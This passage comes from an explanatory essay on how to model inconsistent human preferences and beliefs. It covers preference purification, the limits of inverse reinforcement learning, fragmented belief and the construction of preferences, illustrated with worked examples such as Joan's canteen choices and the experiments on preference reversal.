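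By 2022 Hausman had come to agree that Thaler and Sunstein's position does rely on an inner rational agent. He gives the example of Mary, who is close to being diabetic. She takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She may think that her true self is the one who refuses dessert, but she may really be a "repressed epicure". Hausman would still let a cafeteria nudge people like her towards fruit, because too much sugar is bad for most people. That may well justify the nudge without providing a model of what Mary wants.

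Another reply defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. It gives up the claim that these preferences are already in her head. Suppose Joan intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires her to take the fruit, but intends to take the cake. Her attitudes would be coherent if she intended to take the fruit instead, and we can work this out without assuming an inner agent.

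But Joan would be equally coherent if she stopped intending to stay healthy, which is also a single change. A defender can reply that her concern for her health may be tied to many of her other plans, so dropping it would disrupt more of them. If so, facts about Joan determine which change to make. If the two changes are equally small, however, the defender has to appeal to something else, such as the general truth that health is good for people, and the purified model is then partly a model of what is good for people in general.

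*Permissible preference purification* (2024) defends a compromise in which economists can keep using true preferences as a standard, but must find out why a particular choice depends on its context before they correct it. If Joan took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, correcting her choice seems reasonable, but if she saw both and thought they were about equally good, she made no mistake. This seems the right way to decide which choices to correct, although it makes purification much more work, since a record of what Joan ate doesn't include her reason.

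### People whose preferences are not precise

Even a thorough investigation of the causes might not reveal a precise preference. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that many people are "fuzzy", meaning their attitudes are vague or unsettled, and that purification cannot work for them even in principle.

Her examples involve someone looking for a flat. Suppose this person wants tasteful fixtures but doesn't care about degrees of taste. A hundred flats range from the tackiest to the most tasteful, each differing from the next by something tiny, such as one ornate door handle. The person is indifferent between any two adjacent flats but clearly prefers the last to the first. These preferences are intransitive because "tasteful" has no sharp boundary.

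She may also know how much she likes space, a short commute and nature but have no settled way of trading one for another. Flat A is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. Flat B is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature. Flat C is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. If she prefers whichever of two flats is better in more of these respects, she will prefer B to A for its size and commute, C to B for its size and closeness to nature, and A to C for its commute and closeness to nature.

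Saying that she is really indifferent between A and B doesn't help. Suppose B's building has flats of every size, and the largest is clearly better than A. If she had a complete and consistent ranking, there would have to be an exact size at which a flat in that building became better than A. Perhaps nothing in her attitudes determines that size.

Thoma grants that rationality requires precise and consistent preferences. An estate agent could exploit the flat-hunter's circular preferences, so she has a reason to settle on a ranking. But there may be several rankings she could settle on, and neither the rules of rationality nor her present desires need favour one of them. Thoma calls it the precision fallacy to conclude, from the fact that someone ought to have precise preferences, that a modeller can already measure what she wants precisely. (Parents have to give a baby a name, but it doesn't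 follow that the baby already has one.)

In Allais's puzzle, too, someone who made the two popular choices can become consistent by changing either of them, and there may be no fact about which change better reflects her attitude to risk. Savage made both choices when he first saw the puzzle, although together they violate his own theorem. After redescribing the gambles to himself, he reversed the second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Perhaps he had, but reversing the first would have made him just as consistent.

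When a person's desires don't determine a preference, modellers can easily fill the gap with their own values. Thoma observes that writers on nudging tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier food, and that methods for correcting risky choices impose risk neutrality. A more faithful model would leave some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does. Such a model can still be consistent, so Thoma's argument counts more against complete models of people with vague desires than against consistent ones. It also doesn't apply to people like Gertrude, who make mistakes even though their preferences are clear.

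### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the mistakes

Even if Joan has precise preferences, a modeller still has to work out which of her choices express them and which are mistakes. *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved that even a complete record of what she does in every possible situation would not be enough to do this. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to work out what people want from what they do.

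Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and lapses. Her policy, π, is what she does in each situation. The modeller knows π and wants to find *p* and *R*, so the only requirement on them is that *p*(*R*) = π.

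Any reward function can meet this requirement when paired with a planner that ignores reward functions and always produces π, because the pair fits everything the person does. In the canteen, Joan's policy is to take the item in front, and each row of this table fits that policy perfectly.

| What Joan wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| The item in front: 1 for taking it, 0 for taking the other | She always picks the highest score |
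| The item behind: −1 for taking the item in front, 0 for taking the other | She always picks the lowest score |
| Nothing: 0 for every action | She takes the item in front whatever the scores |
| Fruit: 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | She takes the item in front without considering the other |
| Cake: 1 for cake, 0 for fruit | She takes the item in front without considering the other |

The top row has a reward function *R*, and the next row has its negative, −*R*. A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* do the same thing, and so does someone with no goal who follows a fixed rule that prescribes the same actions. Thaler and Sunstein's reading of Joan is the row in which she wants fruit but doesn't pay attention, but the row in which she wants cake fits her behaviour equally well.

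Watching her in other canteens wouldn't help, because the modeller could extend every row to cover whatever she did there. Asking her wouldn't strictly help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the modeller could choose a planner under which she misreports what she wants.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits can generate Joan's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But the programs for the pairs in the first three rows are only slightly longer than that. For the top row, the program only has to describe her policy, give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does, and add a planner that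 picks the highest score. These strange accounts of Joan are therefore among the simplest that fit her policy.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish any account of a person from its exact opposite. Suppose we reverse the sign of every score in the most sensible description of Joan's wants and biases, and the planner reverses them back before using them. The new description predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but in it Joan wants to avoid everything she wanted in the original.

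These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design a language that gives their preferred theory a one-letter name. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the simplest ones, since it would have to record every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account would be as simple as the strange ones, but its opposite would still be equally simple.

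A wrong guess could have serious consequences for Joan. Whichever reward function a machine maximised for her, the result might fall short of what she wants by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

We do judge what other people want and when they are being foolish, and we often agree with each other. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we must share some assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it. They call these normative assumptions. Davidson's interpreter relies on principles of charity in a similar way. Ramsey's assumption that choices are consistent is especially strong, because it leaves no room for mistakes.

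A popular weaker assumption is that people choose somewhat randomly but pick better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose the cake is in front on 80 days out of 100 and Joan always takes what is in front. A modeller who ignores the layout will see her choose cake four times as often as fruit and conclude that cake is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to her. If the cook had put the fruit in front on those 80 days, the same calculation would have favoured fruit by the same amount. A modeller using this method will mistake errors that always go in one direction for preferences, because only random errors tend to cancel out over many choices.

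Modellers can instead build specific biases into the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the near future. They also describe a more flexible method, in which a computer starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Both approaches can recover what a person wants only if the assumptions about her errors are roughly right, and modellers cannot confirm that from her behaviour alone.

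Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whose method Infante and colleagues also discuss, assume that people prefer more money to less, which is hard to dispute. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads five times in a row, and someone would rather win £10 if the next toss is tails than if it is heads. If she cares only about the money, she must think tails is more likely. That belief is false, so the modeller can correct it and work out how she would have bet without the mistake.

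We can't tell from any assumption that mild whether Joan prefers cake or fruit. A modeller could assume that people want whatever they don't later regret, or that they want to be healthy, or that they choose best when they aren't hungry. Each assumption might produce a consistent ranking, but the rankings might differ. Psychological research could help, since the theorem is only about behaviour and doesn't rule out other evidence about how Joan's mind works. If research showed that she never noticed the fruit, most people would accept that taking the cake was a mistake. But if she noticed both, the research might show only that the layout changed how much she thought about each, and the modeller would still have to decide which layout, if either, led her to choose what she wanted.

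## The view that one mind holds several sets of beliefs

Preference purification requires a modeller to decide which of a person's conflicting choices was the mistake. Fragmentation theories allow that neither choice was a mistake, because a different fragment may have guided each one. The person may contradict herself overall even though each fragment is consistent. A faithful model of her would then be a set of consistent models, plus a rule for which one is active.

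### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs could not all be true, because a street and a railway running in those directions would be at least 50 degrees from parallel.

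Lewis thought he had missed the contradiction because he never used all three beliefs at once. One fragment of his beliefs contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If a passer-by on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If a passenger on the train asks him, he points along the track. To get from the street to the track, or back again, he sets off at right angles to whichever one he is on.

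Neither fragment alone predicts all of this. A model containing only the first, in which the street and the railway both run east–west, would have him point out of the train window. A model containing only the second, in which both run north–south, would have him point along the street. Combining the fragments doesn't help, because it is hard to say what someone who believed the resulting contradiction would do. In each place he behaves like someone with an ordinary but mistaken map, rather than choosing directions at random or giving up. Egan therefore adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that a person's beliefs are more like an atlas than a single map.

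Besides the atlas, a model has to include when the person uses each map. Someone else could have the same two maps but use each where Lewis used the other, and he would point in a different direction from Lewis every time.

Fragments also stop a modeller from concluding from Joan's views on lamb that her father is an admiral. Lewis proposed that a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. We can draw conclusions freely within a fragment, but not from a mixture of fragments. Lewis had believed each of the three claims about Princeton without believing all three together, because no fragment contained them all. Kyburg also denied that people must combine their beliefs, but on his view an author could look at the whole book and still decline to combine the claims in it, whereas Lewis changed his mind as soon as he combined his beliefs.

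### Other reasons for dividing the mind

Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view through a problem about logic. He represented a person's beliefs by the possible worlds she has not ruled out. If she believes that the power is off, and that the computer won't work when the power is off, she has ruled out every world in which the computer works. She should therefore believe that it won't. But people often miss such conclusions. A friend of Egan's, whose television went dark in a thunderstorm, went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. Stalnaker answered that a person can be in several belief states at once, and the beliefs she needs for a conclusion may belong to different ones.

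Stalnaker also described a chess player who plays shrewdly but cannot explain how. In Egan's version, Ron plays an excellent game while giving other players sincere but terrible advice. One set of beliefs guides his moves and another guides what he says, at the same time and place. Which fragment is active must therefore depend on what the person is doing as well as where he is.

Davidson divided the mind to explain irrationality like that of Carlos, the learner driver. The pain of expecting to fail causes Carlos to believe he will pass, but gives him no reason to think it true. Davidson observed that between two people, one person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. A gardener might grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden. The gardener's wish causes the visit, but the neighbour comes to see the flower. Davidson concluded that when a wish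 causes a belief this way in one mind, the wish and the belief must belong to partly separate parts of that mind. Carlos has a motive for keeping his beliefs apart, so pointing out the contradiction may not be enough to end it.

### Matching information to tasks

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing a person with an "access table", which lists situations and the information she can use immediately in each. They compare memory to a phone book. A book sorted by number has the same listings as one sorted by name, but only the first is much help in finding out whose number you have. In their example, Jack can say at once which flat Beatrice Ogden lives in, but can't remember who lives in flat 23-H when asked. If we say simply that he believes she lives there, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect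 him to answer neither.

Their example of a divided mind is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She never hesitates, so she isn't unsure about the beard. Saying that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't is not enough to describe her, because the same would be true of a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one.

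A table can also describe Joan's mixed beliefs about her father's safety.

| What Joan is doing | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Telling her brother how their father is | He is safe living alone |
| Leaving her father's house | He forgets to turn off the gas |
| Going to bed | He could fall in the night |

To predict her behaviour, a modeller combines the table with what she wants, such as protecting her father without wasting money, and assumes that she acts sensibly on the information in the relevant row. Suppose her brother rings to suggest buying their father an alarm to press if he falls. The modeller would predict that she will say he doesn't need one, but that she will order the same alarm if she sees it for sale on her phone in bed that night.

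In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each situation its own set of probabilities, and a modeller can apply the usual rule of maximising expected utility to each set. Suppose the alarm costs £100 and would be worth £600 to Joan if her father fell this year, but nothing otherwise. While talking to her brother, she puts the chance of a fall at 5%, which makes the alarm worth 0.05 × £600 = £30, so she doesn't buy it. In bed, she puts the chance at 40%, which makes the alarm worth £240, so she buys it. Each decision is rational given the probabilities she is using at the time.

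Some changes of answer don't call for another row. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. He thinks the two questions require the same information. Aronowitz (2023), in a review of *The Fragmented Mind*, replies that the second question is easier for anyone, because it supplies the name. Similarly, if the advertisement for the alarm told Joan how often people of her father's age fall, she may have bought the alarm because she had learned something. A modeller should rule that out before attributing separate sets of beliefs to her.

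### A psychological version

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) claim that fragments are real parts of the mind, which Elga and Rayo don't claim about the rows of a table. On their view, each fragment is a store of information that the mind can open independently of the others. The mind removes contradictions within a store but not automatically between stores, and new information normally changes only the store that is open. Several stores can hold copies of the same belief, which would explain why some beliefs are so hard to change.

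Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people create a new store of beliefs when they enter a new environment, with the environment as its heading. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, for example, will recall it faster after a reminder of the café. Subjects that matter to a person, such as birds to a birdwatcher, can also be headings. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose, though they admit this is speculative, that when two contradictory stores are active together, the mind merges them and deletes or moves the weaker belief.

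Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from an experiment in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that there were oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next retracted this. After a ten-minute distraction, over 90% of the readers remembered the correction, but 90% still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire. When asked what could have caused the toxic fumes, one wrote "Burning paint." Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the readers believed both the original message and the correction, and that the question determined which belief they used.

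In another experiment, people guessed facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and were then unexpectedly asked to guess again. Their second guesses were worse on average, but the average of the two guesses was better than either. Suppose the right answer was 30% and someone guessed 20% and then 44%. Those guesses are off by 10 and 14 points, but their average, 32%, is off by only 2. Averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if people had used everything they knew each time, their errors would have been too similar to cancel out.

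They also cite studies of conditioning. If a dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings, then unlearns this in a second room, it will salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first. Humans show the same effect. Other psychologists have found that some intuitive beliefs survive alongside the scientific ones people learn later.

These results are good evidence that the setting affects which information people use, but weaker evidence for separate stores. Someone who searched a single large memory haphazardly would also find different facts on different days, and so make different errors. The readers may have mentioned paint because nobody had offered them another explanation for the fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores that open one at a time and one store that is only half accessible. They say they have no idea how to tell poor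 searching from scattered storage, and suspect that the way people store beliefs is somewhere between separate fragments and a single connected web.

### Whether fragments explain anything

Before this psychological version appeared, Norby argued in *Against fragmentation* that the fragments in theories like those of Lewis and Stalnaker do not correspond to anything psychological. What we remember depends on cues, and each memory has its own. Someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may recall it when given the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus may remind us of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, although many psychologists think one memory system holds both. If someone's beliefs about octopuses and spiders conflicted, a fragmentation theorist would have to divide that system between fragments.

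Norby also thinks that fragments explain nothing. If we ask why Lewis pointed across Nassau Street, a theorist might answer that the fragment containing his belief about the street's direction was active. But saying that a fragment is active just means that its beliefs are guiding what he does, so the answer amounts to saying that he acted on the belief because he was acting on it. Psychologists might discover what makes him use one belief rather than the other, but that discovery would explain his behaviour without any mention of fragments.

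A theorist can't distinguish beliefs from other claims by falling back on the weaker view that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some situations, because people sometimes act on claims they don't believe. When someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving.

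Norby is right that calling a fragment active explains little by itself, but fragments can add to the explanation if they group beliefs together. If Lewis points across Nassau Street, and the belief that the railway is parallel to the street belongs to the same fragment, we can predict that he will say the railway runs east–west too. On the train, we would expect him to say that it runs north–south. A list of cues for separate memories would not imply that he draws these conclusions.

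Such predictions assume that people work out what follows from the beliefs in a fragment, but people do this only up to a point. Schwarz notes in *Logical omniscience* that a person can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. He calls fragmentation "a crude simplification" because the models he knows of don't account for this limit.

Too many fragments can also make a model empty, because it can then fit any set of answers. Suppose a researcher asks Joan the same yes-or-no question in 20 situations. Her answers could form over a million patterns (2²⁰), and a modeller who may give her a separate fragment for each situation can fit all of them. If the modeller says in advance that one fragment guides her at work and another at home, only four patterns will fit, so a match would be impressive. Elga and Rayo recommend enough rows to capture as much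 behaviour as possible, but few enough to keep the description systematic. They leave the balance to judgement.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the number of fragments a person has as a fact about her mind, so a modeller can't add more at will. But psychologists might then find that no such fragments exist. The chapter *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* in *The Fragmented Mind* describes this dilemma as the threat that fragments are "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

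### What a testable model must specify

A modeller who wants to test a fragmented model has to say beforehand what each fragment contains, which behaviour it guides in which situations, and what the person wants. Egan adds that the model should specify which evidence reaches which fragment. Suppose an engineer fits a valve that shuts off the gas automatically at Joan's father's house, and her brother tells her about it on the phone. If the news reaches only the beliefs she uses when talking to him, she will still go back from her car to check the gas. If it reaches all of them, she will drive home. A modeller who didn't choose between these possibilities could explain either result afterwards. (Joan might also go back out of habit, so it would help to know whether she still warns visitors about the gas.)

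The model must also include what happens when conflicting fragments become active together. If they always merged, noticing a contradiction would end it, as it did for Lewis. Aronowitz offers Augustine as a possible counterexample. In the *Confessions*, Augustine describes coming to believe that God is not physical, yet being unable to stop picturing God as something spread through space. He noticed the conflict and fought it, but it persisted.

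### When fragmentation is reasonable

Philosophers have also recently asked whether people are ever right to be fragmented. Egan argues that someone who can't help forming some beliefs unreliably may do better to keep those beliefs from influencing the rest. Similarly, a student convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything may still need her ordinary beliefs to play billiards afterwards.

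In *Fragmented Justification*, a doctoral dissertation from Munich, Pillin (2026) argues that the justification of beliefs is fragmented. The same evidence may justify a claim relative to one fragment but not another, because the person's available information, perspective or practical goals differ between fragments. She argues that fragmented justification keeps the author's beliefs in the preface paradox from conflicting. She gives a similar account of a climate scientist with apparently justified but inconsistent beliefs, and proposes norms for when to fragment and how to put the fragments back together.

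If Pillin is right, reflection will not always remove fragments, and even an endorsed model may need several parts. But unlike Lewis, the author can think about his book and its probable errors at the same time. Since he has access to the same information throughout, his fragments would have to differ in perspective or purpose, which makes it harder to say when he moves from one to the other.

Pillin also develops a version with probabilities, in which a modeller chooses which parts of a person's reasoning, such as her background knowledge, vary between fragments. She observes that the mathematics closely resembles that of imprecise probability, which also uses many probability functions to describe one person. The two could still predict different behaviour. If Joan believed only that the chance of a fall was between 5% and 40%, she might hesitate whenever anyone mentioned the alarm. If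 she is fragmented, she doesn't hesitate, but refuses it on the phone and buys it in bed.

### Different values in different roles

Most of this work is about beliefs, and Egan sets desires aside as a separate and difficult problem. But people also seem to have different priorities in different roles. Suppose Joan tells her grown-up daughter Ruth to go straight home whenever Ruth's little boy is ill, whatever her employer says. At work, where Joan is a manager, she is annoyed when her assistant Daniel goes home to his own sick child in the week of the audit. No simple ranking of family and work fits both reactions.

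A more detailed ranking might fit Joan's judgments, just as a rule about manners explained why Sen's diner left the last apple. Joan may think that parents should put their children first and that managers should protect the work, which would be one consistent set of values that takes roles into account. We could test this if Ruth came to work in Joan's office and her boy fell ill during the audit. If Joan has a single view about roles, she should recognise that both principles apply and may feel torn. If she has separate sets of priorities, her reaction should depend on which set the situation brings to mind. She might be sympathetic if Ruth rings from the boy's bedside, but annoyed if she finds an absence form on her desk.

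Letting values vary as well as beliefs makes it even easier to fit any behaviour, because a modeller can explain each surprising choice by adding a new belief or priority. It also raises the question of whether the rule for switching between priorities is one of Joan's values.

The rule for switching between sets of priorities sometimes clearly does not reflect a person's values. If Joan is stricter with Daniel when he asks for leave at her desk than when he asks at the bus stop, and would be embarrassed to find this out, the rule only describes what her desk brings to mind. But she might defend a different rule, such as keeping family feeling out of the office because she thinks favours for people she is fond of are unfair to everyone else. That rule reflects a value, fairness, that may not appear in either set of priorities. A predictive model needs the switching rule in both cases, but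 an endorsed model should include it only if Joan would stand by it.

We can often judge from the outside whether a rule for switching between sets of beliefs works well. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore does well if her beliefs about Baltimore are available, and badly if only her beliefs about New Brunswick are. A rule for switching between sets of values is harder to judge, because deciding whether an office calls for a manager's priorities or a parent's already involves judging what matters there.

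Joan's own opinion may not settle it either. At her desk she may say that managers have to be firm, and in Ruth's kitchen that she has been too hard on Daniel. If she defended the same rule in both places, we would have good reason to count it among her values. If she didn't, there might be no rule that she accepts as a whole person. A modeller could combine the two sets of priorities with a voting rule, but that would be deciding for Joan, and she may never have valued the result.

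## The view that values are constructed when asked for

Suppose the council asks Joan how much extra tax she would pay each year to clean up the river. She has never thought about it, and after a few seconds she says £20. A modeller who records that Joan values a clean river at £20 a year assumes that the figure, or something that determined it, was in her mind before the council asked. People who purify preferences assume this about true preferences, and fragmentation theorists assume it about the contents of each fragment. Many psychologists think the assumption is often false. On their view, Joan made up the figure to answer the question, and might have made up a different one if the council had asked differently. If so, she had no stored value, consistent or inconsistent, for a model to copy.

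### Preference reversal

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, described pairs of bets like this one. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings per game are about the same, at 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safe bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the risky one.

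In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, picking the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If both answers came from a single ranking, students would have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

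Students chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Carelessness doesn't explain this difference. If each student really preferred one bet and sometimes misreported it, the two reversals should have been equally common in an evenly split group. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no other split of true preferences would fit the figures either, whatever the error rates.

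They then ran the experiment with 14 men who played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student. He had chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points, but priced the near-certain bet at 400 points and the risky one at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through some trades. He would pay her 550 points for the risky bet, swap it for the safe bet he liked better, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer and hold neither bet, and she could repeat the trades.

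The student agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but he couldn't find one to change. He said that lowering his price for the risky bet to 399 would be wrong because the bet was worth more than that to him. He wouldn't choose the risky bet either, because the other bet made him "a sure winner". Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trades, and two refused to change anything.

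The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that something was wrong with the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that they meant to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of 13 possible objections. One was that people may behave oddly around psychologists, so they had economists run the sessions. They also offered special payments, let people say they were indifferent, and tested whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. The reversals remained. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts several later attempts to get rid of them, including one in which the economist Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each person, which reduced the reversals somewhat but still left many.

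### How the form of the answer changes the weights

The leading explanation is that people give more weight to the prize when they name a price than when they choose. Both are amounts of money, so people start from the prize and adjust down for the odds and the possible loss, but they tend to adjust too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, where the right adjustment is from $4 to $3.95. For the risky bet they have to come down from $16 to about $4, and many stop too early. The student in the interview explained that his chance of winning was about a third and that 550 was about a third of the prize. He had left out the possible loss. But when he chose between the bets, he talked about little except the chance of losing.

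If the shared units are responsible, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and two colleagues tested this with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. So the shared units seem to explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

One possible explanation is that people making a choice look for a good reason, and tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute. In a study by Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that, at the original figures, only 4% of them would have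 chosen the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for part of the view that people's choices show what they want and only their prices are mistaken. Suppose Joan chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the risky bet at $6. They would then ask her to choose between $5 and each bet. If she takes the $5 over the risky bet, she has overpriced that bet by the standard of her own choices. If she takes the risky bet over the $5, the $5 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the risky one, her choices are circular. Only 10% of reversals involved circular choices, and overpricing of the risky bet accounted for nearly two-thirds.

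So the choices of most people who reversed could have come from a consistent ranking. But Slovic warns that "overpricing" is only a name for the gap between the two methods, and doesn't mean that the choice was right. In the road-safety study, for example, someone who picks the programme that saves more lives may be expressing what she cares about most, or may be avoiding the work of deciding how much money a life is worth.

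### Slovic's thesis

Slovic concluded that equivalent ways of asking about a preference often give different rankings, and that people construct their preferences as they answer. Economists usually assume that the rankings will match, just as a balance and a spring scale agree on which of two stones is heavier. Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire is closest to the truth about preferences.

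He limits this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments, houses, careers and environmental policies. In one experiment he describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each improvement was worth to them. They tended to choose the air, for which there are nobler reasons, but to put a higher price on the computer, perhaps because computers have familiar prices. About 41% chose one improvement but put a higher price on the other. Joan's £20 for the river is an answer of this kind.

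The experiments on reversal are good evidence that people construct some of their preferences. They can't establish that people construct all of them, because they rely on a preference that nobody constructed in the laboratory, the preference for more money over less. Without it, a higher price wouldn't be a sign of greater value. The student was sure of this preference throughout, and it was why the trades bothered him. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection with the same title as Slovic's article, Lichtenstein and Slovic also claim only that people "often" construct their preferences.

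An answer can also be worked out when asked for and still be the same every time. Most people remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 24, and if they are careful they always get 408. The student chose the same bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time. He seems to have had one reliable method for choosing and another for pricing, and the two disagreed. In arithmetic, two methods that disagree can't both be right, because only one answer is correct. But if nothing beyond the student's methods determines which bet he prefers, neither method is wrong.

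### Survey answers as samples

Political scientists found a similar problem in opinion polls. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have no ready-made opinion as specific as the question. Instead, they have a collection of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other. The theory makes three assumptions. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, though recent thoughts have an advantage. People answer by averaging whatever has come to mind.

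Suppose Joan has ten considerations about public spending, six for more and four for less. If she answers on the first one she thinks of, she will say "more" 60% of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, the chance rises only to about 56%. If she thought of all ten, she would say "more" every time. (Zaller and Feldman report that about half of people repeat their answers after six months, though other theories can explain that too.)

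Interviewers looked for considerations directly by reading people a question and asking, before they answered, what came to mind. About three-quarters of them showed some conflict on each of three issues. In May, one teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers may have been sincere, and the teacher may not have felt any conflict on either day.

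Questions can also bring considerations to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Presumably the earlier question made them think about fairness. But the effect is not universal. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) varied how questions framed four issues, and support changed on two of them.

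On this account, people construct their answers from considerations that may last for years. A modeller could therefore try to list Joan's considerations about spending, most of which she had before anyone asked, instead of looking for her opinion. The list would contain reasons on both sides without being contradictory, because "schools need money" and "government wastes money" can both be true.

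Some opinions seem more settled than this. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defends the sampling model but says his earlier work neglected attitudes that politicians cannot easily change, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some of these may not show up in polls until an event brings them out. He also thinks researchers are far from knowing what people mean by their answers.

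### Chater's stronger claim

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater defends the strong claim in *The Mind is Flat*. He argues that we produce our thoughts and motives in the moment and that unconscious thought is a myth. He compares people with characters in novels. There are no facts about Anna Karenina's life beyond what Tolstoy wrote, even though readers feel that she has hidden motives. Chater thinks our sense of hidden depth in real people is the same kind of illusion.

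As Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) explain in a review, Chater extends an argument about vision. We take in detail only near the point we are looking at, yet we seem to see a whole room sharply. Whenever we wonder about a corner of the room, we look at it and see it in detail, so we assume we had been seeing it that way all along. Similarly, when Joan wonders whether she cares about the river, she gets an answer so quickly that she thinks she looked it up. Chater also draws on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made.

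The argument about vision shows that Joan could be wrong to think she had looked up her answer in memory, but not that she always is, since people do look up some things, such as their own phone numbers. The comparison with Anna Karenina is also misleading in one respect. If Tolstoy never mentions whether Anna would pay to clean up a river, nobody can find out. But there is a fact about what Joan would say if the council asked her tomorrow, and another about what she would say if it asked for a choice instead of a price. On a dispositionalist view, having a belief or desire consists only of facts like these, so Chater's psychology could be right and Joan would still have beliefs and values.

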